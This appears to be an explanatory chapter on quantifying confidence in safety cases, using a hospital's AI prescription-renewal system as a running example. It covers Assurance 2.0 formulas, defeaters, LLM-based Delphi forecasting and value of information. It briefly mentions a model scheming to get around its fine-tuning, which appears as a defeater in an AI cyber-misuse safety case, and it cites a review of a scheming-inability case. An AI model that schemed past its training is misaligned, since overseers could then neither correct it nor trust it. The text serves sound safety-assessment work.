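Garrabrant and colleagues propose a market-based standard for limited reasoners. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner sets prices, and a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow but reliable process proves theorems one by one. Simple programs act as traders and look for mistakes in the prices. For example, if shares in a statement and its opposite together cost less than $1, a trader can buy both and profit without knowing which is true.

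The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one by combining all possible traders into a single firm, giving each trader a budget and a weight. Each day the algorithm uses the firm's trading strategy to set prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

They proved that such a reasoner's probabilities converge and become consistent in the limit. It learns to recognise patterns among theorems, often long before it could prove each case. If it finds no quick way to predict distant digits of pi, it learns to assign about a 10% probability to each one being a 7.

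This is an important theoretical result, but a decision-maker can't use it to check a probability. Its guarantees concern the long run, so the probability assigned to a particular statement today could be badly wrong. There is also no general way to calculate how long a theorem's probability will take to get close to 1, because a method that could do so could also determine which statements have proofs, and no method can do that. The algorithm is far too slow to use and doesn't choose what to reason about next. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use".

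The hospital can still judge an unchecked calculation by the record of similar ones. If 1 in 100 of the statistician's past analyses contained a serious mistake, a sensible starting estimate is a 99% chance that the next one has none.

Computer scientists have long had to make such judgements about unproved assumptions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that the worst cases of a logic puzzle called 3-SAT take exponentially long to solve, and the "strong" version, SETH, made a stronger claim. A table reproduced in Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* gives the complexity theorist Ryan Williams's personal estimates of the likelihood that each was true: 70% for ETH and 25% for SETH. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) described both as "widely believed to hold". In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted ETH, and therefore SETH as well.

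About three in ten claims held at 70% confidence should turn out false, so one refutation can't show that 70% was a bad estimate. It does show the danger of treating a widely believed claim as certain. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) cites the history of ETH to illustrate the limits of the usual evidence for such hypotheses, including algorithm designers' long experience.

Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed ETH and have now lost that support, but their practical conclusions may still hold. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm does no better than trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, which is more than any computer could store. If someone relied on ETH only to argue that a particular puzzle was too hard for this kind of method, this algorithm doesn't make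 their conclusion wrong, even though their premise was false.

### Does doubt about doubt reduce confidence to nothing?

The group's 97% is a judgement that could be wrong, and so could the group's opinion of how reliable that judgement is. David Hume turned this worry into an argument for total scepticism in *Of scepticism with regard to reason* (1739). He argued that we should correct every judgement for the weakness of our faculties, then correct the correction, and so on forever. Each correction lowers the probability, "till at last there remain nothing of the original probability".

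On a common reading of the argument, each doubt multiplies confidence by the reliability of the judgement being doubted. If every level of judgement is 90% reliable, confidence is 81% (0.9 × 0.9) after two levels and about 0.5% after fifty.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2020), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, show that this multiplication omits a term at each level, like P(claim | flawed) × P(flawed), for the chance that a belief is true even though the judgement supporting it is wrong. Suppose that a belief at any level is 90% likely if the judgement above it is right, and 50% likely if it is wrong. The first level gives 90%. The second gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 86%, and the third gives 84.4%. Each further level lowers confidence by less, and it converges to 83.3%.

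Further doubt can also raise confidence. Atkinson and Peijnenburg give a second example in which the two probabilities are 80% and 30%, and the person starts out thinking the judgement is as likely to be wrong as right. Confidence begins at 55% and climbs towards 60%. In *Skepticism about Reasoning*, Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012) explain why the effect of further doubt depends on facts about the particular case and not on a general rule. An estimate that may be mistaken could be too high or too low, and someone who doubts an earlier doubt may have reason to return to the original belief.

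Some Hume scholars reject such readings because they think he was describing how a belief loses its force in the mind. But someone setting a probability can answer the argument by including the missing term.

The hospital group can deal with the whole regress by averaging. If it thinks the true chance that the argument is sound is equally likely to be 95% or 99%, the average is still 97% and its confidence in the claim doesn't change. But it might learn that people usually overrate their own arguments, and decide that 91% is as likely as 97%. The average is then 94%, and confidence in the claim falls from 98.4% to 96.9%, even in the more favourable case where the claim has a 50% chance of being true if the argument is flawed. Evidence of a bias in one direction justifies this reduction, but the mere possibility of being wrong about this too gives no reason for another.

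Ord and colleagues applied the same test to their own work. Suppose there were a 90% chance that they were mistaken and that people should take safety reports at face value. The report put the probability of the catastrophe at 1 in a billion, and they put it at 1 in a million. Weighting the two estimates by the chance that each is right gives about 1 in 10 million. Even with that much doubt about their method, the probability is still about 100 times the report's estimate, compared with 1,000 times if their method is right.

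### When the target is above the ceiling

The group is 97.5% confident, and better test results for the same argument could raise that to at most 97.6%, short of the 98% target. The group can refuse to act, find another argument, reduce the possible loss, or reconsider the target.

Refusing is the right choice if nothing else changes, because switching the system on has an expected loss of half a million dollars. The case for refusing is strongest when the loss would be permanent or would fall on people who never agreed to the risk, and when the benefit can wait. But a rule against acting whenever an argument might be flawed would forbid every action. Critics of Ord and colleagues made this objection with the example of dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks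 cancel out. In the hospital case, the argument that the doctor's check is safer could also be flawed, and it deserves the same scrutiny.

A second line of argument directly raises the limit on how confident the group can be. Suppose the group finds an argument based on the system's record at other hospitals, with a 10% chance of being flawed. The first argument has a 3% chance of being flawed, so if the two fail independently, the chance that both are flawed is 0.03 × 0.10, or 0.3%. If one sound argument is enough to make the claim 99.9% likely, and the claim is 20% likely when both are flawed, the group's confidence rises to 99.7%. An argument much weaker than the first can therefore help a great deal, but only if it doesn't share the first one's weak points, as two studies would if both left out children.

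The 2008 analysis of the LHC used this approach. It argued that black holes would decay under several physical theories, and that any that didn't decay would probably be unable to lose their electric charge. Even stable, neutral ones, it argued, would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Having several arguments from the start is much better than replacing each one after it fails. A string of replacements is evidence that the people making the arguments are less reliable than they think, or that they chose the conclusion first. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who worked on the safety reviews, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion".

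When nobody can quantify the chance that an argument is flawed, Johnson suggests that judges look at who made it and how. They should be more sceptical if the experts' careers depend on the answer, or if the argument is so complex that it leaves the experts many choices. A hospital could apply the same tests to a vendor's safety case.

Reducing the possible loss lowers the target instead of raising confidence. This is especially useful because it can work against a mistake that nobody has identified. If the system renewed only low-risk medicines, the gain might fall to 1 million dollars and the possible loss to 19 million. The target would then be 19/20, or 95%, and the group could switch the system on with 97.5% confidence. But treating fewer patients would leave the target at 98%, because the loss and gain would shrink in proportion and the target depends only on their ratio. For a disaster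 like the one people feared at the LHC, there may be no way to reduce the loss.

The group could also question the target, since the 98 million dollars is an estimate too. It may be too high, and it may leave out the harm to patients who wait for a doctor. But a group that has just missed its target has a motive to find such reasons, so it should change the figure only if it would have made the same change after passing comfortably. It should also look equally hard for costs that would raise the target. Someone with nothing to gain from the system should approve the change.

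Refusing to state numbers is worse than revising them openly. Johnson reports that CERN's physicists learned from the earlier collider dispute to avoid talking about probabilities, and that officials had instructions to call the risk zero. That spared them from saying how much risk to the planet was acceptable, but it left everyone else unable to judge whether the safety argument was strong enough.

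The hospital's best first step is probably a second argument, because the shortfall is only half a percentage point and other hospitals' records may already exist. If those records share the same weaknesses, limiting the system to low-risk medicines is safer than arguing for a lower target.

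## Combining the evidence into one judgement

The hospital group may now have a clean sample of renewals, a proof about the guard program, the statistician's argument and other hospitals' records. Its 98% target applies to one claim, so the group has to combine this evidence into a single confidence figure. Engineers have formulas for calculating confidence in a safety case's main claim from confidence in the evidence. The arithmetic is easy, but different formulas give very different answers from the same numbers.

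### Logic first, numbers last

Assurance 2.0, developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, is a method for building and judging safety cases. Assessors first check the logic of the argument, then search for defeaters, and only then put numbers on the remaining doubt.

In February 2025, Barrett and colleagues tried the method on part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. That part claims that if someone uses the AI for a new type of attack, the developer will detect it and take the AI offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five days, and the developer takes the AI offline within one more day.

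To check the logic, reviewers ask whether the main claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Here it need not be, because one, five and one add up to seven only if each step starts as soon as the last one ends. In Assurance 2.0, the builders write down such a condition as a "sideclaim". Reviewers can then ask whether it is realistic, for example whether anyone would start updating the safety case if the previous step ended on a Saturday night.

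The search for defeaters found two serious ones. New types of attack have gone unnoticed for weeks, and managers under commercial pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure. Until somebody resolves a defeater, the claim it challenges and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. Bloomfield and Rushby let builders accept a defeater as residual doubt only if the risk is small, and they want assessors to consider how small risks add up, because ten unresolved warnings from a code scanner might be tolerable when a hundred would not be.

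People who build a safety case usually want it to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing opponents to look for flaws, first inside the team, then elsewhere in the company and finally outside it. They mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that teams should record their reasoning about each defeater, especially when they dismiss one, so that later reviewers can check it.

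The aim is an "indefeasible" assurance case, which *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) defines as one whose developers have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change their assessment. Nobody can be sure of having reached that point, and even an indefeasible case would not make the claim certain. Numerical estimates express the uncertainty that remains.

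### Multiplying confidences or adding doubts

Suppose a claim depends on *n* smaller claims, including any sideclaims. Call the confidence in each one *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, and the doubt in each one *d*₁ = 1 − *c*₁, *d*₂ = 1 − *c*₂ and so on. Assurance 2.0 originally offered two formulas. One multiplies the confidences, on the assumption that the smaller claims are independent:

confidence = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ.

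The other adds the doubts. It gives a minimum that holds however the claims are related:

confidence ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ), or zero if the doubts exceed 100%.

The hospital group got 97% for the statistician's argument by multiplying the confidence levels for its three parts. Adding the doubts in those parts (0.1%, 2% and 1%) and subtracting the total from 100% gives almost the same answer. When doubts are small, the two methods nearly always give similar answers.

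The two formulas' results differ more in the cyber case. Barrett and colleagues assigned seven invented probabilities, ranging from 60% to 90%: one to the evidence for each of the three smaller claims, one to each sideclaim attached to that evidence, and one to the condition that there are no delays. Multiplying them gives 17%. The other formula gives zero because the doubts add up to 150%. Zero means only that the argument guarantees no minimum confidence, and the shutdown might still work.

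They then worked backwards to find how much confidence each part would need. If all seven parts have the same confidence *p*, reaching 95% overall requires *p*⁷ = 0.95 under the first formula and 7*p* − 6 = 0.95 under the second. Either way, *p* is about 99.3%. For a 98% target like the hospital's, *p* is about 99.7%, because a total doubt of 2% split among seven parts is less than 0.3% each. With 70 parts, each could have only about 0.03% doubt.

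Barrett and colleagues thought even 99.3% would be extremely difficult to justify when the claims concern what attackers and executives will do. They also pointed out that the seven parts were a small piece of a larger case, and that 95% might be too low for serious harms.

### Four ways to support a claim

By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either formula for general use. Calculated confidence drops at each level of the argument, so the main claim of a large case always scores low, almost regardless of how good the argument is. Barrett and colleagues had noticed that adding any claim that is less than certain also lowers the score, so a thorough safety case can look worse than a sketchy one.

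In the logic of a safety case, every smaller claim is necessary, but some cover different risks while others give further grounds for believing the same thing. The new method is therefore based on how much of the doubt about the main claim each smaller claim removes. The table shows the four main cases, using Bloomfield and Rushby's example of three smaller claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

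| Relationship | Hospital example | Formula for confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse: independent grounds for the same claim | A sample review and other hospitals' records | 1 − *d*₁*d*₂*d*₃ | 99.7% |
| Partitioned: each covers a separate share of the risk | Adults and children | *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + *w*₃*c*₃, where the weights *w* are shares of the risk | 85% with equal weights |
| Contained: one covers everything the others do | A partial second reading of the same renewals | The largest of *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ | 90% |
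| Cumulative: each builds on the ones before | Detecting an error, reporting it and correcting it | *c*₁ × (*c*₂ if 1 is true) × (*c*₃ if 1 and 2 are true) | 76% |

The cumulative result assumes that the second claim is 89% likely if the first is true, and that the third is 95% likely if the first two are. These figures are higher than the original 85% and 80% because success at one step makes success at the next more likely. Multiplying the three original figures gives 61%, and subtracting the sum of their doubts from 100% gives 55%. The same three numbers can produce anything from 55% to 99.7%, so assessors should spend more time on how the claims are related than on whether one is 85% or 87% likely.

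Whichever formula they use, assessors then multiply the result by their confidence in the sideclaim that the formula fits. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. But if the assessors are only 90% sure that the methods are different enough for this formula to fit, confidence falls to about 89.5%.

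The multiplied figure can't be right as a final figure, because testing alone gave 95% and the second method also supported the claim. Multiplying treats the argument as worthless if the two methods overlap, but the assessors could then rely on the better method alone.

The hospital has two arguments, the statistician's (97% confidence) and one from other hospitals' records (90%). If they are independent, they leave a combined doubt of 0.3%. Under strict multiplication, the group would reach 98% confidence only if it were at least 98.3% sure that the arguments are independent. If it instead falls back on 97% when they overlap completely, it needs to be only about 37% sure of their independence.

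The partitioned formula needs care for the opposite reason. Suppose the group is 99% confident that the system meets the limit for adults and 80% confident that it does so for children, who account for a tenth of the risk. The weighted average is 97.1%, which is reasonable for a claim about one patient who could belong to either group. If the claim is that the system meets the limit in *both* groups, confidence can't exceed 80%, and an average would hide the problem with children.

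When the claims depend on one another in more complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts affect which others, with probabilities attached. In their example, a program passes its tests. The result depends on both the program and the answer key that defines a pass, which are both based on the same specification. With their invented numbers, a correct program passes 98.5% of the time, but an incorrect one also passes 33% of the time, mainly because the answer key is poor. Checking first that the specification is clear enough to test reduces the 33% to 13%. In the hospital's trial, the reviewing doctors serve as the answer key, so checking their judgement could be more useful than having them review another thousand renewals.

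### A second look at the cyber case

The three steps in the cyber case depend on one another, since nobody can respond to an attack that monitoring has missed. The estimates for the steps (48%, 81% and 56%) are already conditional on the earlier steps having worked, so multiplying them is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby get 21.8%, or 17% after including the 80% confidence that there are no delays.

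The result is low even with the new method, because the invented inputs are low and every step has to work. A seven-part chain would still need about 99.7% confidence in each part to reach 98% overall.

Confidence in a whole safety case need not fall towards zero, because other parts of the case may have a different structure. If two arguments for the same claim each give 86% confidence and are truly independent, together they give 98%. A developer with a long chain may therefore gain more from adding a separate safeguard, such as automatically blocking suspicious accounts, than from perfecting every link.

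### Where the individual numbers come from

The formulas' results are only as reliable as the confidences people enter. A claim that restates a test result can get a confidence close to 100%, but other claims require a forecast, such as whether executives would take a profitable system offline within a day.

The Delphi method is an established way to get such forecasts. Experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them roles such as economist and policy analyst. The panel stopped when the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final average gave more weight to copies whose estimates had changed little between rounds.

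As a validation test, the panel answered 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, all settled after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The copies also tended to disagree more on questions that the panel got wrong, although this result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

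Good calibration does not by itself show that forecasts are useful. If 40% of the events happened, a forecaster who said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone tell which events were more likely. This matters here because the panel gave less extreme probabilities than Metaculus. Most of the questions also had little to do with safety cases.

Barrett and colleagues asked the panel, made up of 50 copies of one model, about eight defeaters to the cyber case. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around its fine-tuning. Ten repeat runs gave similar answers. An auditor could reproduce these figures, which is hard to do with human judgements, but all 50 copies can make the same mistake. A panel of identical copies of one of today's much stronger models would still have this weakness.

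For now, Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts, alone or with help from AI. The hospital could ask doctors, a pharmacist and a statistician to write down their estimates before they hear anyone else's. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly suggests that outside reviewers should ideally decide which parts of a case are weakest before they read the developer's opinion.

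### Which defeaters to tackle first

A safety team has to resolve every defeater eventually, but a good order can save months of work. Barrett and colleagues would start with defeaters that attack the reasoning, followed by those that could force the largest changes to the system or the argument, since such changes can make other work obsolete. They rank the rest with a score:

score = (probability that the defeater is right + gain in confidence from refuting it) / effort.

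Each term is a number from 0 to 1, and a team can give the terms different weights. In the cyber case, refuting the defeater about undetected attacks would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, a gain of 0.08. With a probability of 0.75 and an effort of 0.6, this defeater scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38. The defeater about ignored shutdown procedures scores 0.85, and refuting it would raise confidence only to 20%, so the team should investigate undetected attacks first.

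The order seems sensible here, but adding the first two terms is a mistake. A defeater with a probability of 0.9 and no effect on confidence would score 1.5 for the same effort, ahead of both of the real defeaters. Multiplying the terms would avoid this. The score also treats defeaters as independent, although a company that is slow to notice attacks may well be slow to shut down too.

It is also unclear how much confidence a team should gain from refuting a defeater. The calculation raises confidence, but perhaps confidence should only return to where it was before anybody raised the doubt. Barrett and colleagues leave this open. The answer probably depends on whether the team had already allowed for doubts of that kind.

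### Should anyone trust the numbers?

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found that all could give implausible results. They concluded in their 2017 paper that such methods "require further validation" before anyone uses them to help decide whether to deploy a critical system. The people who proposed the methods had mostly illustrated them with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against historical cases.

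One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples has 20 smaller claims, 19 of them strong and one very weak. Many formulas for combining them give a high overall score, even if the weak claim is essential. In another counterexample, confidence that a list of hazards is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.01%, but confidence that the system is safe falls only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors using Assurance 2.0 would reject both arguments before calculating a number, because they could not accept the weak claim or the incomplete list as true. Their formula would also give the second example a suitably low figure of 0.009%.

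A third counterexample shows that the average depends on how people divide up an argument. The average of two claims at 95% and 50% is 72.5%. If someone splits the first claim into ten pieces and gives each of them 95%, the average rises to 90.9% with no new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived and say that confidence in each smaller piece would be lower. A simpler answer is to weight the pieces by their share of the risk. The ten pieces together then count for as much as the original claim did, and the average stays at 72.5%.

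These replies deal with the extreme cases. They work less well for a claim that an assessor accepts with, for example, 75% confidence, because the claim could pass the logic check and averaging could then hide the remaining doubt. More importantly, they don't provide the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for, because nobody has shown that safety cases with a score of 95% are right about 95% of the time.

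In a survey of 19 practitioners that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 also had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to make a weak case look rigorous.

Avoiding numbers has its own dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, when officials interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways. Words also make it difficult to trade one kind of assurance against another. Rushby gives the example of early nuclear regulators, who assumed that a protection system had faults and required enough testing to show that it failed less than once in 1,000 demands. Had they accepted 90% confidence that it had no faults at all, tests showing less than one failure in 100 would have been enough, because

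chance of failure = chance of a fault × chance of failure if there is a fault = 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000.

Research on numerical methods continues. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) points out that in purely qualitative methods a defeater either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged, so these methods can't record that a claim has become somewhat less likely.

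Barrett and colleagues conclude that the figures are useful for comparing arguments and finding weak points, but that nobody should trust them as absolute values. But the hospital has to compare an absolute value with its 98% target. It can at least recalculate with the lowest and highest inputs its experts consider reasonable. If all the results fall on the same side of 98%, the exact figure doesn't matter. If they fall on both sides, the group doesn't yet know whether it has met the target, and reporting a single figure such as 98.2% would hide that.

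### Risks that never entered the argument

No formula can account for a hazard that everyone left out. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI are especially likely to leave out hazards because they usually start with a few dangerous abilities. Safety engineers instead start by listing the ways a system could cause harm. They try to eliminate each hazard, reduce the likelihood or severity of those they can't eliminate, and record who accepted the remaining risk. They continue this until the system goes out of use.

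Feakins and colleagues also criticise the template on which the cyber case is based. The template supports the claim that an AI poses no risk of new types of cyberattack directly with evidence, without an argument for why that evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues used a version that fills in some of the missing steps, which is how they found so many places for doubt.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) makes the related criticism that developers tend to assess a model's abilities in isolation, although the harm depends on the people, software and procedures around it. For example, a vendor could show that its model rarely picks a wrong dose without considering what happens when a tired pharmacist stops reading its warnings.

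These criticisms are convincing, but established practice isn't proven either. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics' point that little robust evidence shows safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries have adopted them largely because they seem sensible. Safety cases can also become a paper exercise, as a review found after a British Nimrod military aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The hospital should therefore ask the vendor for its list of hazards and for examples of design changes the list led to. If it led to none, the vendor may have written the list after making the design decisions.

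### Does the decision-maker understand the case?

A good safety case used to be reliable evidence that the team who wrote it understood the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that it no longer is, because teams work under time pressure and AI can produce a coherent document that nobody has thought through. The paper calls a good safety case "necessary but not sufficient" as evidence of understanding.

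One proposal is that whoever makes the decision should also write a personal statement about it. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering. The decision-maker should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it and say how it might need revising. Proposed tests of this understanding include defending the case without help from AI and finding the flaw in a plausible but faulty AI-written argument.

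Nobody can master every detail of a large safety case, so the decision-maker can rely on experts if the statement gives the reasons for trusting them. The statement also lists what the decision-maker doesn't understand, along with whether the decision depends on it. The hospital's chief executive doesn't need to know how the guard program's proof works, but she does need to know that the proof covers only overdoses and recorded allergies. Otherwise she might think it supports the whole claim.

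Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried the approach on an invented robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write some of its code. Over 12 weeks, a team of four found that they couldn't justify deployment as originally proposed, and changed the proposal to a decision about funding more safeguards and collecting more evidence. Writing the personal statements also made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to build.

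The trial shows that the process can improve a decision, but not that it can reveal whether someone understands a case, because nobody took the tests the team designed for decision-makers. Large organisations also risk having each person rely on someone further down, with the chief executive relying on the head of technology, who relies on the safety engineers.

A short version would still be worth an hour of the hospital executive's time. Someone outside the project could ask her how the 98% would change if the reviewing doctors had missed half of the dangerous errors, or if the other hospitals' records also left out children. If she can't say whether the group would still meet its target, she isn't ready to approve the system.

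## Deciding whether more checking is worth its cost

The hospital group is 97.5% confident in its claim and needs 98%. It could pay for another check, such as an outside review of the trial, but that would take time and might not change what the group does. Before paying for a check, the group can work out the most that check could be worth.

### When a check has value

The **value of information** is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, compared with deciding now. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer gave a classic treatment in their 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, and the engineer Ronald Howard developed the idea further later that decade. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes an earlier example from a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson, in which a photographer must decide whether to travel to a country town on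 Sunday to take pictures that need fine weather. A forecast is worth paying for only if it might change his decision.

A check is worth doing only if at least one possible result would change the decision. Otherwise, even an accurate and careful review has no value to the person who ordered it.

A good first step is to calculate the value of perfect information, which is how much an infallible answer about the claim would be worth. No real check can be worth more. In *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, Srivastava (2026) uses this value as an upper bound when companies choose which AI trials to fund, then calculates the value of what the specific trial could teach. If that is less than the trial's cost, Srivastava recommends against the trial unless the company has another stated reason for it. For example, a "shadow" run, in which an AI system handles real cases without its decisions taking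 effect, can show how often the system makes mistakes but not how much money it saves, so the run has no value for a decision that depends only on savings.

### The prescription example

If the group switches the system on now, it has a 97.5% chance of gaining 2 million dollars and a 2.5% chance of losing 98 million:

0.975 × 2 − 0.025 × 98 = 1.95 − 2.45 = −0.5 million dollars.

Keeping the doctor's check is worth zero, and the group should keep it if it learns nothing more. With perfect information, the group would switch the system on only if the claim were true, gaining 2 million dollars 97.5% of the time and nothing otherwise. Perfect information is therefore worth 1.95 million dollars.

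Now suppose an outside review would catch a false claim 80% of the time and wrongly reject a true one 5% of the time. Before the review, the chances of each combination of claim (true or false) and result (accepted or rejected) are as follows.

| | Review passes the claim | Review rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim true** | 0.975 × 0.95 = 92.625% | 0.975 × 0.05 = 4.875% |
| **Claim false** | 0.025 × 0.20 = 0.5% | 0.025 × 0.80 = 2% |

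After a pass, the group's confidence is 92.625 / 93.125, or 99.5%, so it switches the system on. After a rejection, its confidence is 4.875 / 6.875, or 71%, so it keeps the doctor's check and gains nothing. The review is therefore worth

0.92625 × 2 − 0.005 × 98 = 1.8525 − 0.49 = **1.36 million dollars**.

The group should buy it at any price below that, ignoring for now the time it takes.

A weaker review might catch only 10% of false claims while still rejecting 5% of true ones. The chance that the claim is false and passes is then 0.025 × 0.90, or 2.25%. A pass raises confidence only to 97.6%, and acting on it would lose an expected 0.35 million dollars. The group would keep the doctor's check whatever the result, so the review is worth nothing. A review that also rejects 5% of true claims would have to catch at least 24% of false ones to be worth anything.

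Information is worth most to someone whose confidence is exactly at the target. At 98% confidence, perfect information is worth $1.96 million. At 99%, the group would already switch the system on, so perfect information is worth only $0.98 million, the value of avoiding a 1% chance of losing $98 million. At 99.9%, it is worth less than $0.1 million. At 50%, it is worth $1 million, because half the time it would show that the claim is false and the group has nothing to gain from switching the system on.

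In a lecture at MIT, de Neufville suggests quickly screening out any test that costs more than half the value of perfect information, because real tests are far from perfect. He adds that he can't document the rule. Under this rule, we would reject the outside review at 1.1 million dollars, even though it is worth 1.36 million. The rule is a reasonable way to decide which proposals deserve a proper calculation, but when the calculation is this short, doing it is better than relying on the rule.

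The result also depends on whose losses count. If the group counted only the 18 million dollars it would have to pay, and not the 80 million that patients would bear, it would switch the system on now and expect to gain 1.5 million. The outside review would then be worth only about 0.26 million to it. A group that ignores other people's losses will therefore check too little and act too soon.

Regulators who can require checks face a harder comparison. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) considers an evaluation necessary only if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the evaluation, and any disruption from giving evaluators access to sensitive parts of a model. Effectiveness is difficult to compare because evaluations provide different kinds of information about a risk.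 The hospital avoids much of this difficulty because it has one claim and one decision. Its 80% and 5% figures are also estimates, but it could test them by giving the reviewers some old trials with known flaws.

### When another round of the same check is worth nothing

Of the hospital's 2.5% doubt, 2.4 percentage points come from the chance that the statistician's argument is flawed, and only about 0.1 from the chance that the argument is sound but the claim is false anyway.

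Reviewing more renewals in the same way can reduce only that 0.1. Even an unlimited number of reviews would catch only about 4% of false claims, while a check that never rejected a true claim would have to catch more than 20% of false ones to change the group's decision. More reviews of this kind are therefore worth nothing, because the confidence ceiling is below the target.

More testing also loses value when the ceiling is above the target. Suppose the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the claim would still be true half the time if the argument were flawed. The ceiling is then 99.5%. A perfect check for false claims hidden by a flawed argument would be worth $0.49 million. If the remaining doubt from sampling is 1%, removing all of it is worth about twice as much, $0.97 million. Once testing has reduced that doubt to 0.1%, removing the rest is worth only $0.1 million, while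 the value of checking the argument hasn't changed. The group should then stop paying for reviews and pay someone to examine the argument.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines a new source's marginal value as what it adds to existing information. This value can be close to zero if the source mostly repeats existing evidence, however useful the source would be alone. It can also be much larger than the source's value alone. For instance, a doctor and an AI system might each have too little evidence of a rare disease to justify treatment, but their combined evidence might be enough.

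The hospital's checks can work the same way. Suppose two checks each catch 20% of false claims and never reject a true one. Neither is worth anything alone, because a pass leaves confidence just under 98%. If they catch false claims independently of each other, together they catch 36%, and the pair is worth about 0.38 million dollars. If they always catch the same false claims, the pair is worth nothing. So if the group considers proposed checks one at a time, it could mistakenly reject each as too weak.

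A new presentation of existing evidence overlaps with that evidence completely. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation calculated from a model's inputs and its prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. It may still help real people, who don't extract everything from the data they have. But the paper cites an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions that found no significant improvement from explanations. If the vendor offers a new dashboard of the same trial results, the group should ask what its doctors would notice there that they had missed before.

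### Can free information do harm?

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence, if each probability is correct for the evidence behind it. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good answered by proving that making a free observation before choosing never lowers the expected value of the choice, and raises it if some result would change which choice is best.

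Torsell sets out Good's proof. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the expected value that action *j* contributes through the cases in which the observation gives result *k*. Someone who looks first can choose the best action for each result, while someone who chooses now must use one action for all of them. The theorem follows because

Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*).

Switching the system on gains 1.36 million dollars across the cases where the outside review passes the claim and loses 1.86 million across the cases where it rejects it. Keeping the doctor's check gains and loses nothing in either case. Switching the system on only when the review passes the claim therefore gives 1.36 million. Taking the same action whatever the review finds gives at most zero, because switching the system on in every case loses 0.5 million overall.

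The theorem assumes that the decision-maker will respond correctly to the evidence. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that rationality can require people to refuse free and relevant information if they are unsure they will update their beliefs properly. A hospital executive who knows that she overreacts to vivid reports may do better to let a colleague read them first.

People often treat overlapping evidence as independent, a mistake Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. Suppose the vendor gives the group a free report that reanalyses the trial data. If the group treats it as an independent outside review, its confidence rises from 97.5% to 99.5% and it switches the system on. Its confidence should have stayed at 97.5%, so the mistake costs it an expected half a million dollars. In Amin and colleagues' model, weak AI advice can harm people's decisions when it overlaps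 with what they already know, but an AI that shares little of their information still helps them even if they make this mistake.

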